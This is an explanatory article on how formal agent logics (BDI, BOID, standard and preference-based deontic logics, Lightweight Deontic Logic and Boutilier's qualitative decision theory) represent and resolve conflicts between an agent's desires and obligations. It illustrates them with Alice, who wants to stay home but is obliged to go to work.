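# How agent logics decide between conflicting desires and obligations

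## What it means for desires and obligations to conflict

An artificial agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions. It can want to do one thing while being obliged to do another that is incompatible with it, and its designer has to decide how it will choose. Jensen (2012), in *Organization-Oriented Programming in Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the example of an agent called Alice, who wants to stay at home but has an obligation to her employer to go to work. She knows that her employer will fire her if she does not turn up.

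*Deciding Between Conflicting Influences* (Jensen, 2013) proposes a method for choosing between conflicting desires and obligations, based on what the agent prefers and what it expects to happen. Jensen describes such conflicts as mainly a problem in open systems, where the agents come from many makers. A designer who controls every agent can often give each one desires that match the aims of the whole system. In an open system nobody can count on that, so an organisation imposes obligations, which may conflict with what the agents want.

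Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. Thomason (2016) argues in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* that deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, covers only a small part of it. Traditional deontic logic describes the states an agent should stay within, but not the planning, selecting and committing that lead to an action. Alice's designer therefore could not work out what she will do from a complete list of her obligations alone.

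### Beliefs, desires, obligations, goals and intentions

Much of the work on this question starts from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human practical reasoning. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) presents a version for software builders, in which beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are its motivation, and intentions are the outcome of its deliberation. For example, Alice believes that it is not snowing and desires to stay at home. If she decides to go to work and holds to that decision, going to work is her intention.

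Agent logics represent intentions separately because conditions can change while the agent is deliberating. In Rao and Georgeff's example of an air-traffic system, the wind can change while the program is computing a landing sequence or carrying one out. If the program reconsiders at every step, it may run out of time to act, but if it never reconsiders, it may follow a plan that no longer fits. A stored intention lets the program keep to a choice and reconsider it only when something significant has changed.

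*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the cycle that a BDI agent repeats. A belief revision function checks observations from the agent's sensors against its existing beliefs and updates those beliefs. An option generation function then produces desires from the updated beliefs and the current intentions, and a filtering function keeps the desires that seem realistic and achievable as intentions. The intentions determine the plan, which in most implementations a programmer has written beforehand, and the plan determines the actions. For example, Alice looks out of the window, sees no snow and corrects her belief about the weather. She then forms a desire to stay at home, judges it achievable and stays in. No step in this cycle considers her obligations to her employer.

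To fill that gap, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) added obligations as a fourth component in *The BOID Architecture*, classing desires as internal motivation and obligations as external. Traum and Allen define obligation more exactly in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, a paper on conversation that starts from a set of rules of behaviour. An action is obligatory if the rules entail that it occurs and forbidden if they entail that it does not; otherwise the rules leave it open. On this account, beliefs bear on whether an action is possible and likely to succeed, desires on how desirable it is, and obligations on whether it is permissible. An agent can still break a rule, and others can then hold it accountable.

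"Goal" is the least consistently used of the five terms. Agiollo and Omicini describe desires as the agent's goals, while Rao and Georgeff distinguish the two because desires may be incompatible with one another. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) define the difference precisely in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*. A desire is any outcome the agent finds acceptable, even if it is incompatible with others. A goal is a preferred outcome. Two incompatible outcomes cannot both be goals, and if the agent cannot rank them, neither becomes one. An intention is an acceptable outcome that does not conflict with the agent's beliefs. The stricter sense of "goal" is the one that matters for Alice, because an outcome becomes a goal in that sense only after the agent has chosen between competing motives.

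### Ranking possible worlds

Logicians usually represent what an agent prefers by ranking possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, described with the propositions the designer has chosen. Two propositions, "it snows" and "Alice goes to work", give four worlds. In Jensen's example, Alice prefers that it does not snow, but if it does, she prefers to stay at home. These preferences produce the following order.

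| Level | Worlds |
|---|---|
| Most preferred | No snow, at work; no snow, at home |
| Next | Snow, at home |
| Least preferred | Snow, at work |

This is a total preorder. Following Jensen's convention, u ≤ v means that u is at least as preferred as v, so smaller is better. The relation is transitive, so if u ≤ v and v ≤ w, then u ≤ w. It is also connected (or complete), so for any two worlds either u ≤ v or v ≤ u. When both hold, the worlds tie, as the two snow-free worlds do here. A total preorder therefore ranks the worlds in levels, with one or more worlds on each.

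Connectedness is the stronger of the two assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), Halldén, whose 1957 book is the usual starting point for the subject, made it an optional addition to one of his two theories and an axiom of the other. In the second theory, "equally good" means only that neither option is better, so a tie is the same as a failure to compare. Thomason doubts that people always have a complete ranking. Even a moderate restaurant menu with a wine list allows more than 400,000 combinations, and diners choose without ranking them all. The assumption is easy to meet with four worlds, but each further proposition doubles the number. Adding "Alice loses her job" makes eight, before the designer removes any that are impossible.

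In the table, staying at home ranks above going to work only among the snowy worlds. On a clear day the two tie, which is not clear from the plain statement "Alice wants to stay at home". The ranking also does not yet include the obligation or the threat to her job. A list of what Alice wants and a ranking of worlds are therefore separate pieces of information, and a designer has to supply both.

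### Conflict within an attitude and between attitudes

Broersen and colleagues call a conflict internal when it arises within one attitude and external when it arises between attitudes. In their examples, obligations conflict internally when a person ought to be honest and polite but an honest answer would be rude, and desires conflict internally when someone wants both to smoke and to be healthy. A desire conflicts externally with an obligation when someone wants to smoke in an office in a non-smoking area. Alice's case is also a conflict between a desire and an obligation. Broersen and colleagues count fifteen types of conflict, one for each combination of the four attitudes, from a single attitude to all four together.

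The difference matters to a designer because a policy that resolves one kind of conflict may not resolve the other. A rule such as "obligations come before desires" settles the smoker's case but doesn't help the person torn between honesty and politeness. Conflicts between norms also vary in how easy they are to see. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) sorts them into three types, a division that goes back to Ross in 1958. A conflict is direct when the two norms concern equivalent behaviour, as when one rule requires Alice to go to the office and another forbids it. It is indirect when one behaviour entails the other but is not equivalent to it, as when one rule requires her to drive to work and another forbids her to use the roads. It is intersecting when the behaviours only overlap, as when a duty to speak to customers conflicts with a ban on telephone calls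 only if a customer phones.

Many conflicts arise between desires and obligations that are logically consistent. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, imagine an agent who has an obligation to settle a debt, desires a holiday and intends to attend a conference. He could do all three if he had the money, but he believes he can pay for only one. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) likewise lists shortages of time and budget among the causes of conflict between goals. Whether an agent faces a conflict can thus depend on its beliefs, and a false belief can create a conflict or hide one.

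Beliefs also matter because many obligations hold only under certain conditions. In Jensen's example, people normally expect an agent to go to work, but not in snowy weather. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) states more generally that an agent must determine which norms apply before it selects an action, and that it may have only partial or unreliable beliefs to use. If snow cancels Alice's duty, she has no conflict to resolve on a snowy day.

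### Where the contradiction begins

If the duty does apply, Alice's situation is D(¬w) together with O(w), where D(p) means "Alice desires p", O(p) means "Alice has an obligation to bring about p", w means "Alice goes to work", and ¬ means "not". D(¬w) holds when she stays at home in every world that satisfies her desires, and O(w) holds when she goes to work in every world that satisfies the rules. These two sets of worlds need not overlap, so the formulas are consistent as a description of Alice.

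The conflict becomes a problem when both contents have to become goals. A planner given both w and ¬w must find a course of action that ends with Alice both at work and not at work, which is impossible. This is why Agiollo and Omicini require an agent's intentions, but not its desires, to be consistent. Rao and Georgeff include axioms in their logic that require intentions to be consistent and closed under implication. They apply the same two axioms to desires, even though their informal account lets desires be incompatible. Under those axioms, D(w) and D(¬w) cannot both be true, so a designer who recorded Alice's obligation as a second desire would have a contradictory description of her before she decided anything.

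### Why an obligation is not one more desire

Jensen has a different objection to treating obligations as desires, which is that it loses the agent's reason for acting. An agent that desires to move a box typically just wants to move it. An agent that "desires" to pay a bill before the due date more likely wants to avoid a fine, and has to pay the bill to do so. If a programmer stores "pay the bill" as a desire like any other, the link to the fine is lost. If the creditor then waived the fine, the stored desire would be as strong as before, even though the reason for it had gone.

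Traum and Allen reach a similar conclusion without appealing to penalties. A child who has to apologise for hitting her younger brother has an obligation that conflicts with her goals, so it would be wrong to describe the apology as one of them. They also describe a politician at a press conference who has an obligation to respond to a question but a goal of not answering it. A reply that reveals nothing satisfies both, so an agent whose goal conflicts with an obligation does not always have to give one up.

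Designers can also err in the opposite direction and make obligations unbreakable. Broersen and colleagues note that programmers seldom represent norms explicitly because they assume that a program already models ideal behaviour. Following Frank Dignum, they answer that an autonomous agent can violate its obligations, for instance when a contrary desire is stronger. The planner in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* treats norms as constraints on plans rather than as motives. A planner of that kind would reject a plan to stay at home without comparing it with any other. Alice would face no conflict because her designer had already decided it for her, which may be right for a safety rule but seems heavy-handed for office attendance.

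Jensen's own solution is a broader category, the decision influence, which covers anything the agent might choose to intend, whether it began as a desire, a request from another agent or an obligation to an organisation. In a talk on the paper, Jensen lists eating breakfast, going to work and taking a vacation as one agent's influences. Going to work is an obligation and the other two are desires. Once an influence is on the list, its origin has no effect on the procedure. An obligation affects the decision through the consequences the agent expects from violating it. If violations normally bring a sanction, the designer ranks worlds with the violation and the sanction as more expected than worlds with the violation and no sanction.

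This keeps the fine attached to the bill, but it invites the objection that an obligation is more than its penalty. In one of Thomason's cases, a state highway official wants to join an engineering firm, but the law makes officials in that position wait a year. A lawyer advises that prosecution is almost certain if the official takes the job, but unlikely to succeed if the official joins as an independent contractor at similar pay. The official becomes a contractor, which the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers judged unethical. An agent that took account of obligations only through their sanctions would reason the same way as the official. Jensen's model allows for a better agent, since the agent's own preferences could rank worlds with broken duties low, but the designer would have to include that preference.

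### What a decision procedure takes in and returns

Dastani and van der Torre describe an agent that takes in observations and outputs intended actions. The agent first generates goals, choosing between desires and obligations at this stage, and then generates plans. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) similarly describe an agent that reasons from its beliefs, desires, obligations and intentions to goals that a standard planner can pursue.

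Jensen's procedure needs four inputs: a set of possible worlds ranked both by preference and by how expected each world is, the list of influences, the agent's beliefs, and the propositions the agent can control. Jensen takes the idea of the two rankings from *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory*, in which Boutilier wanted to use the elements of classical decision theory without requiring numbers. Alice can control whether she goes to work but not whether it snows, so snow never counts as a consequence of her choice. Her list of influences contains only "go to work" and "do not go to work".

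Jensen's method returns a nonempty set of influences, and the agent may pick any one of them. Broersen and colleagues' architecture instead returns an extension, a consistent set of conclusions that the agent adopts together. If Jensen's set contains both "go to work" and "do not go to work", either option is acceptable, but an extension containing both would be a failure. In the 2012 version of the example, Jensen gets this pair for Alice on a clear day because the four worlds represent only whether it snows and whether she goes to work, not whether she loses her job.

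## Choosing a logic that can state the conflict

Alice's desire D(¬w) and her obligation O(w) are consistent because they have different operators. But if she has also promised her sister to stay at home today with a sick child, she has both O(w) and O(¬w). These obligations share an operator, and many logics do not allow both to be true. Her designer needs a logic that does before any method can choose between them.

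### Why the standard logic fails

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes standard deontic logic (SDL) as the most cited and studied system in the field. SDL adds three principles to classical propositional logic, with O(p) meaning "p is obligatory". The first is that if O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q), where → means "if … then". The second, the consistency axiom, is that if O(p), then not O(¬p), where ¬ means "not". The third is that every logical truth is obligatory. Two rules follow from these principles. By aggregation, if O(p) and O(q), then O(p ∧ q), where ∧ means "and". By inheritance, if p logically entails q, then O(p) entails O(q).

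With these rules, Alice's two obligations contradict each other almost at once:

1. O(w), from her contract.
2. O(¬w), from her promise.
3. Not O(¬w), from line 1 by the consistency axiom.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. The obvious repair is to delete the consistency axiom, but that does not help:

1. O(w) and O(¬w), as before.
2. O(w ∧ ¬w), by aggregation.
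3. O(q) for any q, by inheritance, because w ∧ ¬w entails every q.

Alice now has an obligation to burn down the office and another not to. Logicians call this deontic explosion. In the semantics of SDL, O(p) is true when p holds in every acceptable world, and the consistency axiom corresponds to the requirement that there is at least one such world. No world has Alice both at work and not at work, so her two obligations leave no acceptable worlds. Any q is then trivially true in all acceptable worlds, which makes it obligatory. Goble (2003) points out in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* that, to avoid this, a logic that keeps inheritance and classical logic has to give up aggregation as well as the consistency axiom.

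### Giving up aggregation

Brian Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic allows conflicting obligations in the most direct way. It gives each world a collection of sets of worlds instead of one set of acceptable worlds, and O(p) is true at a world when the set of all p-worlds belongs to that world's collection. The empty set never belongs, so nothing impossible is obligatory. Any superset of a member is also a member, which preserves inheritance. But the intersection of two members need not be a member, so the set of at-work worlds and the set of at-home worlds can both belong even though they don't overlap.

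Goble gets a similar logic by ranking worlds. On the usual account, O(p) means that p holds in all the best worlds, so there have to be best worlds. For Goble, O(p) is true as long as there is a threshold, meaning a p-world such that every world at least as good as it is also a p-world. If the ranking is reflexive, transitive and connected, the result is exactly SDL. Connectedness rules out conflict. Suppose world *a* is the threshold for O(w) and world *b* the threshold for O(¬w). One of them must be at least as good as the other. If it is *a*, then Alice would have to stay at home in *a*, but w is true in *a*. The same argument works for *b*. Without connectedness, the two worlds can be incomparable, so both obligations can be true. Goble calls the resulting logic P. Adding aggregation to P turns it back into SDL.

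Conflicts are possible here because worlds can be incomparable, not because no world has to be best. Goble shows that requiring best worlds adds no theorems to SDL, and that a ranking with only two levels, ideal and less than ideal, is enough to produce SDL. Jensen's method uses connected rankings, which rule out incomparability, so a designer who derived Alice's obligations from one of them could not record both the contract and the promise. Jensen's list of influences, which is separate from the ranking, can contain both.

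Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, gives each normative standard its own ranking. "Ought" can then mean required by at least one standard or required by all of them. Alice ought to go and ought to stay in the first sense, but has no obligation either way in the second.

The loss of aggregation is a real cost in everyday cases. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, consider the commands "honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother". The sensible conclusion is to honour your father, but nobody can reach it without combining the two. A tempting compromise is to combine obligations only when their contents are consistent. This fails as well, in a derivation that van der Torre and Tan name after Bas van Fraassen, who met the problem in 1973. Let f be any proposition that is compatible with Alice staying at home, and let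 ∨ mean "or":

1. O(w) and O(¬w).
2. O(w ∨ f), from O(w) by inheritance.
3. O(¬w ∧ f), from line 2 and O(¬w) by consistent aggregation.
4. O(f), by inheritance.

So Alice again has an obligation to do almost anything. Van der Torre and Tan respond by restricting the order of the steps. A reasoner may combine the original commands and then weaken the result, but may not combine conclusions it has already weakened. This blocks line 3 but still allows the father example. The drawback is that the logic needs two kinds of obligation, one for each phase. In *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte build on Goble's work and restrict aggregation according to context.

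A designer can also keep aggregation and weaken a different rule. Restricting inheritance has some appeal of its own, because inheritance produces Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter entails a duty to post it or burn it. Paraconsistent logics instead drop the classical rule that a contradiction entails everything, which is a large change if the designer's only problem is with "ought". *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) applies a family of these logics to moral dilemmas. The first system cannot accommodate a conflict between an obligation and a strong prohibition, so dilemmas of that kind need the other systems.

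### Working from the commands

Van Fraassen wondered whether "ought" sentences alone could capture the reasoning, or whether a logic also had to refer to the commands behind them. His proposal refers to the commands. The score of a possible outcome is the set of commands it fulfils. O(p) is true if some outcome where p is true has a score that is not contained in the score of any outcome where p is false.

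John Horty later recast this as default reasoning. A program treats each command as a default rule and applies as many as it can without inconsistency. Different choices of rules lead to different extensions, and O(p) is true if p follows from at least one. Alice has two extensions, one where she goes to work and one where she stays at home. Each gives her an obligation, but neither obliges her to burn anything down. The commands about honouring parents fit into a single extension, from which "honour your father" follows. In a more cautious version, O(p) is true only if p follows from every extension. Alice then has no obligation either to go to work or to stay at home, so a planner could not detect that she is about to let somebody down.

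The results of these methods depend on how the designer divides up the commands. Suppose the commands are "go to work and send the report" and "do not go to work". Under the cautious version, Alice has no duty to send the report, because the extension that keeps the second command drops all of the first. If the designer splits the first command in two, "send the report" is in both extensions and Alice has a duty to send it, though an employer who wrote the instruction as one sentence probably didn't intend that choice to affect her duties.

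Jörg Hansen's 2005 logics for prioritised imperatives add a ranking of the commands. Hansen favours a mechanism due to Gerhard Brewka and Bernhard Nebel, in which a program goes through the commands from most to least important and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. If the contract outranks the promise, Alice ought to go to work. But someone has to supply the ranking, and commands of equal rank can still produce several answers. One important command also defeats any number of lesser ones. And once the program has discarded the promise, its conclusions don't indicate that Alice might owe her sister an explanation.

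### What an agent owes after a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that comes into force when the agent violates another obligation. For instance, if Alice stays at home, she should at least ring the office. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* connects such obligations with making the best of a bad situation. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, consider them key for systems of autonomous agents, because such agents may decide to violate a norm. If a decision procedure returned "stay at home" and stopped there, Alice would not make the call. The designer therefore has to feed the decision back in as a fact, and needs a logic that gives the right result when the facts include a violation.

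The usual test is James Forrester's gentle murderer, from 1984. Smith should not kill Jones. If Smith does kill Jones, he should do it gently. Smith kills Jones. With k for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith kills Jones gently", van der Torre and Tan derive the problem in SDL as follows:

1. O(¬k), k → O(g), and k.
2. O(g), from the second and third premises.
3. O(k), by inheritance, because killing gently entails killing.

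The consistency axiom makes O(k) contradict O(¬k), although the original sentences are consistent. Using a logic that tolerates conflict is not enough to solve this. Goble's P has no consistency axiom, so it would avoid the contradiction, but its inheritance rule would still give Smith an obligation to kill. Smith could satisfy every norm by leaving Jones alone, so his situation isn't a dilemma.

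Some logicians blame inheritance for the result, while others blame the form of the second premise. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reads that premise as meaning that the killing ought to be gentle, which does not imply that there ought to be a killing.

Inheritance cannot be the whole problem, because ordinary contrary-to-duty cases fail in SDL too. Roderick Chisholm's puzzle of 1963 concerns a man who ought to help his neighbours, but Alice's phone call has the same structure. Let c mean "Alice rings the office to say she is not coming":

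1. She ought to go to work: O(w).
2. It ought to be that if she goes, she does not ring: O(w → ¬c).
3. If she does not go, she ought to ring: ¬w → O(c).
4. She does not go: ¬w.

The first two lines give O(¬c) and the last two give O(c), which is a contradiction in SDL. Writing both conditionals in the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬w → c), it follows from O(w), and if line 2 becomes w → O(¬c), it follows from ¬w. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports near-universal agreement that SDL cannot represent the conditional in line 3.

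José Carmo and Andrew Jones respond by separating two senses of "ought". As *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) explains, their logic has one operator for what should ideally be the case and another for what should be the case after a violation. If Alice is not at work, she ideally ought to be there, but she actually ought to ring in.

They have revised their axioms several times since 1997, but problems remain. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an odd result from three axioms of their latest system, using a student whose possible grades run from A down to F. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C. In either case, it ought to be "A or C". One axiom extends this to the case in which the grade is anything from A to D. Under another, an obligation still holds when the options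 narrow, provided that the agent can still fulfil it. So if A is no longer available and the grade will be B, C or D, it still ought to be "A or C", which now means C. The student ought to get a C even though a B is available. An agent that used these axioms when its best option was unavailable could therefore pass over the best one left.

Kjos-Hanssen also proves that the strongest version of the 1997 system has very few models. In the only interesting ones, a single world is forbidden and the agent's only obligation is to avoid it. These models are too limited for Alice's case, which requires distinguishing staying at home and ringing from staying at home without ringing. Kjos-Hanssen checked all the mathematical claims in the proof assistant Lean.

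### From "if" to "ought"

Alice's phone call depends on factual detachment, the step from "if A, then B ought to be the case" and the fact A to the conclusion that B ought to be the case. Logicians write the conditional obligation as O(B | A). In Chellas's early treatment of conditionals, O(B | A) means that A strictly implies O(B), which allows factual detachment. But van der Torre and Tan note in *Contextual Deontic Logic* that logics of this type cannot represent the contrary-to-duty cases consistently.

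The main alternative, from Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, ranks worlds. O(B | A) is true when B holds in all the best A-worlds, and a plain obligation O(B) is true when B holds in all the best worlds overall. Suppose the best worlds for Alice are those where she goes to work and does not ring, followed by those where she stays at home and rings, and then those where she stays at home and does not ring. This ranking makes both O(w) and O(c | ¬w) true without contradiction.

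Suppose that Alice does stay at home. O(c) is still false, because in the best worlds overall she is at work and makes no call. Her being at home does not change which worlds are best, so her conditional obligation does not become a plain one. This is why logics based on preference generally do not allow factual detachment.

One good reason for the resistance is that adding unrestricted factual detachment to such a logic brings back Forrester's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects on moral grounds that unrestricted detachment would let the mere fact that someone is going to commit an avoidable murder create an obligation to commit it gently. Many defenders of the ranking approach therefore allow detachment only when A is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it.

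If the duty to ring arises only once Alice's absence is settled, it may come too late for a running agent. Her absence is perhaps settled when the last train leaves, but she should ring before then, while she could still set off. A designer could treat her decision not to go as settling the matter, but then an agent could exchange a duty for a lighter one by deciding to break it.

Hansson's approach also can't apply a general obligation to a more specific situation, so "Smith should not kill Jones" no longer implies "Smith should not kill Jones in the morning". Van der Torre and Tan recover some of these inferences by attaching an "unless" clause to each obligation. They define these obligations in a preference logic of Boutilier's in which worlds can be incomparable. In their example, someone ought to buy apples or pears but ought not to buy apples. It follows that they ought to buy pears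 unless they buy apples, so the obligation lapses if they do. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gets a similar effect by requiring the obligations that a rule produces to be consistent with the known facts. Someone who kills ought then to kill gently, but the obligation not to kill still holds when no facts are assumed.

### A small logic for norms

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, by Thorsten Engesser and Agata Ciabattoni, takes a simpler approach, starting from Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic and applying obligations and prohibitions only to atoms, which contain no "and", "or" or "not". A designer can write O(w), and F(w) for "w is forbidden", but not O(w ∧ c) or O(w ∨ c), a restriction that partly reflects the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, in which a command has a single goal. The restriction blocks Ross's paradox and van Fraassen's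 derivation at the first step, since both need an obligation containing "or".

In this fragment, no plain obligation entails a different one, so a program can treat O(w) as a simple proposition and use ordinary propositional logic. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that evaluating a formula this way always gives the same result as treating O(w) as an obligation.

Lightweight Deontic Logic (LDL) then adds conditional norms. The designer states each norm explicitly, for example O(c | ¬w), and an axiom allows factual detachment, so that this norm and the fact ¬w give O(c). LDL doesn't define the conditional as an ordinary "if … then", because that is true whenever its condition is false. When it isn't snowing, every norm beginning "if it snows" would be true, including absurd ones.

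Alice's morning might be written in LDL with s for "it snows" and i for "the child is ill". Her contract gives O(w | ¬s), her promise gives F(w | i), and the rule about absences gives O(c | ¬w). It is not snowing, the child is ill, and Alice stays at home, so O(w), F(w) and O(c) all follow, without a contradiction or an explosion of further duties. A rule against ringing in when she does go to work, F(c | w), has no effect because she stayed at home. The gentle murderer is also unproblematic, because F(k) and O(g) are both true and no rule leads from O(g) to O(k).

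Deciding whether an LDL formula can be true in some model, known as satisfiability, is NP-complete, just as it is for ordinary propositional logic. To check a formula, a program adds one "if … then" statement for each explicit norm in it and passes the result to a standard solver. No known solver is fast on every input, but existing ones handle many large practical problems.

This simplicity has drawbacks. A designer cannot write "honour your father or your mother" as an obligation without introducing a new atom for the whole phrase, and then "honour your father" no longer follows from the two commands. The moral objection to unrestricted detachment also applies, because a Smith who is going to kill ought to kill gently even while he could still refrain. F(k) remains true too, so he has no excuse. LDL does not rank one norm above the other. Engesser and Ciabattoni leave that to a separate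 step, which gives each norm a weight and minimises the total weight of violations. They add operators for belief but none for desire, so a designer would have to represent Alice's wish to stay at home in some other way.

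## Stating what the agent prefers, tolerates and expects

Jensen draws on a logic called QDT ("qualitative decision theory") to represent that wish, and the two rankings of possible worlds come from this logic. Boutilier's *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994) gives the fullest account of QDT.

Boutilier starts from a planner that has a goal but no second choice. If it is told to deliver parts A and B by 5 pm and cannot find B, it does nothing, although delivering A alone might have been useful. Classical decision theory avoids this by giving each outcome a numerical utility and each event a probability. But getting the utilities means asking the user at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, while qualitative decision theory (QDT) needs only the order of the worlds.

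### Two rankings of the same worlds

A QDT model has four parts, written ⟨W, ≤P, ≤N, φ⟩. W is a set of possible worlds, and φ assigns to each atomic proposition the set of worlds where it is true. In the preference ordering, w ≤P v means that w is at least as preferred as v. In the normality ordering, w ≤N v means that w is at least as normal, or as expected, as v. Both orderings are total preorders.

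The two rankings cover the same worlds but are otherwise independent, so the most expected world can also be the least preferred. Each ranking gives the order of its levels but not the distance between them, so a designer cannot say in QDT that one step down in preference matters as much as two steps down in normality.

Boutilier defines everything else with operators that refer to the worlds above or below a given world w. The operators for preference are as follows, where α is any formula:

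| Formula | True at w when |
|---|---|
| □P α | α holds in every world at least as preferred as w |
| ■P α | α holds in every world less preferred than w |
| ◇P α | α holds in some world at least as preferred as w |
| ◆P α | α holds in some world less preferred than w |
| U α | α holds in every world |
| E α | α holds in some world |

Boutilier writes ■P, ◆P, U and E as boxes and diamonds with arrows above them. U α is short for "□P α and ■P α", and E α for "◇P α or ◆P α". The normality ordering has its own operators, such as □N, which work in the same way. Both orderings use the same U and E, because a formula that holds in every world still does however the designer ranks the worlds.

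### What the agent prefers and tolerates

The central definition is that of conditional preference:

I(B|A) = U¬A ∨ E(A ∧ □P(A → B))

Boutilier reads I(B|A) as "ideally B, given A". The formula is true if A is impossible, or if there is some world where A is true (an A-world) such that B holds in every A-world at least as preferred as that one. With finitely many worlds, this means that B holds in all the most preferred A-worlds. The longer definition is needed for infinite models, where the A-worlds might keep getting better without end.

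In Alice's four worlds, the two without snow tie for best, followed by snow with Alice at home and then snow with Alice at work. I(¬w|s), "ideally she stays at home, given snow", holds because s → ¬w is true in the world with snow and Alice at home, and in every world at least as preferred. It is true in that world because she is at home, and in the two snow-free worlds because it isn't snowing.

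A preference without a condition, I(B), means that B is true in all the most preferred worlds of the whole model. I(¬s) is true for Alice, since she would ideally have no snow.

Tolerance is the dual of preference:

T(B|A) = ¬I(¬B|A)

B is tolerable given A when not-B is not required. If there are finitely many worlds, this means that B is true in at least one of the most preferred A-worlds. I and T are related as "every" is to "some". The word "tolerable" can mislead, because people ordinarily tolerate things that are second best, but in QDT a second-best outcome is not tolerable. If it snows, going to work is intolerable for Alice even if she would mind it only slightly.

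As long as A is possible, I(B|A) and I(¬B|A) cannot both be true. That leaves three cases: the agent prefers B, it prefers not-B, or both are tolerable. On a clear day Alice is in the third case, since T(w|¬s) and T(¬w|¬s) are both true. Boutilier calls such cases "don't care conditions". If A is impossible, every preference given A is trivially true and nothing is tolerable.

Boutilier also reads I(B|A) as a conditional obligation and T(B|A) as a conditional permission. If both B and not-B are tolerable, the agent may do either, which *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) calls bilateral permission, or liberty. On this reading, the preference part of QDT matches the logics of Hansson and Lewis. Like them, it does not allow factual detachment, so learning that A is true does not turn a preference conditional on A into an unconditional one. The agent instead has to ask what is ideal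 given all the facts it knows.

Preferences under the same condition can be combined. If I(B|A) and I(C|A), then I(B ∧ C|A), because B and C both hold in all the best A-worlds. Permissions do not combine in this way. On a clear day Alice may go to work and may stay at home, but she cannot do both, so an agent that collected everything it tolerates into one plan could end up with a contradiction.

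### Comparing two propositions

A ranking of worlds does not settle how to rank propositions, since a proposition such as "Alice stays at home" is true in good worlds and bad ones. Logicians call this the lifting problem. Boutilier's definition is:

A ≤P B = U(B → ◇P A)

A is at least as preferred as B if, for every world where B holds, there is a world where A holds that is at least as preferred. The best A-worlds are then at least as good as the best B-worlds. By this test, Alice has no preference between going to work and staying at home, because the best world for each is one without snow, and these two worlds are equally good.

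A much stronger statement is U(C → □P C), which ranks every C-world above every world without C. Boutilier suggests it for requirements that hold whatever else happens, such as delivering to a certain customer on time. The statement is false when C is "Alice stays at home", because she prefers a clear day at work to a snowy day at home.

A third option is to compare only worlds that are alike in every other respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Benthem, Girard and Roy argue that this is what Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of preference logic, meant by "preference". Staying at home then ranks equally with going to work if the day is clear, and higher if it is snowing. This comparison is perhaps closest to what people mean when they say that Alice wants to stay at home.

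In *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, an earlier paper on QDT (1993), Boutilier objects that very few goals pass a test of this kind. Taking an umbrella is better than leaving it if it rains and worse if it doesn't, so neither taking it nor leaving it can be a goal. A goal that did pass would be safer to act on, because no later discovery could make it a mistake. I(B|A) gives no such assurance, but a designer can use it to state a general preference and then list exceptions.

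### Exceptions and the umbrella

Boutilier also uses the umbrella to show how exceptions work. Let r mean "it rains" and u "I have my umbrella". A user can tell an agent to bring the umbrella if it rains, I(u|r), and to leave it at home otherwise, I(¬u|¬r). The user can also combine I(u|r) with I(¬u), "ideally no umbrella". The two are consistent because I(¬u) concerns only the best worlds overall. Together they imply that none of those worlds are rainy, so the user has also stated a preference for dry weather, I(¬r).

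Now suppose the user adds that an umbrella is unnecessary in a car, I(¬u|r ∧ d). All the statements are still consistent, but they have a surprising consequence:

1. In the best rainy worlds, the user has an umbrella, by I(u|r).
2. If the user were driving in one of those worlds, it would also be one of the best worlds with rain and driving.
3. The user would then have no umbrella, by I(¬u|r ∧ d), which contradicts line 1.
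4. So in the best rainy worlds the user walks: I(¬d|r).

A user who likes walking in the rain will be content with this. One who would rather drive will want to add I(d|r), which makes the set of statements inconsistent. The mistake is in I(u|r), which should have been I(u|r ∧ ¬d), "bring an umbrella if it rains and I am not driving".

The same thing happens with every exception of this form, because it is a theorem of the logic that if I(C|A) and T(¬C|A ∧ B) both hold, then I(¬B|A) does too. This means that whenever a special circumstance overrides a preference, the agent would ideally avoid that circumstance. This is reasonable for rain and snow but not for welcome exceptions. If Alice's designer writes that she ideally goes to work, but ideally stays away on the day her sister gets married, then Alice would ideally have the wedding not take place that day. The designer can avoid this by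 writing the exception into the general rule, so that Alice ideally goes to work given that there is no wedding. But a rule with many exceptions would then have to list them all, which is the tedious work that conditional preferences were supposed to avoid.

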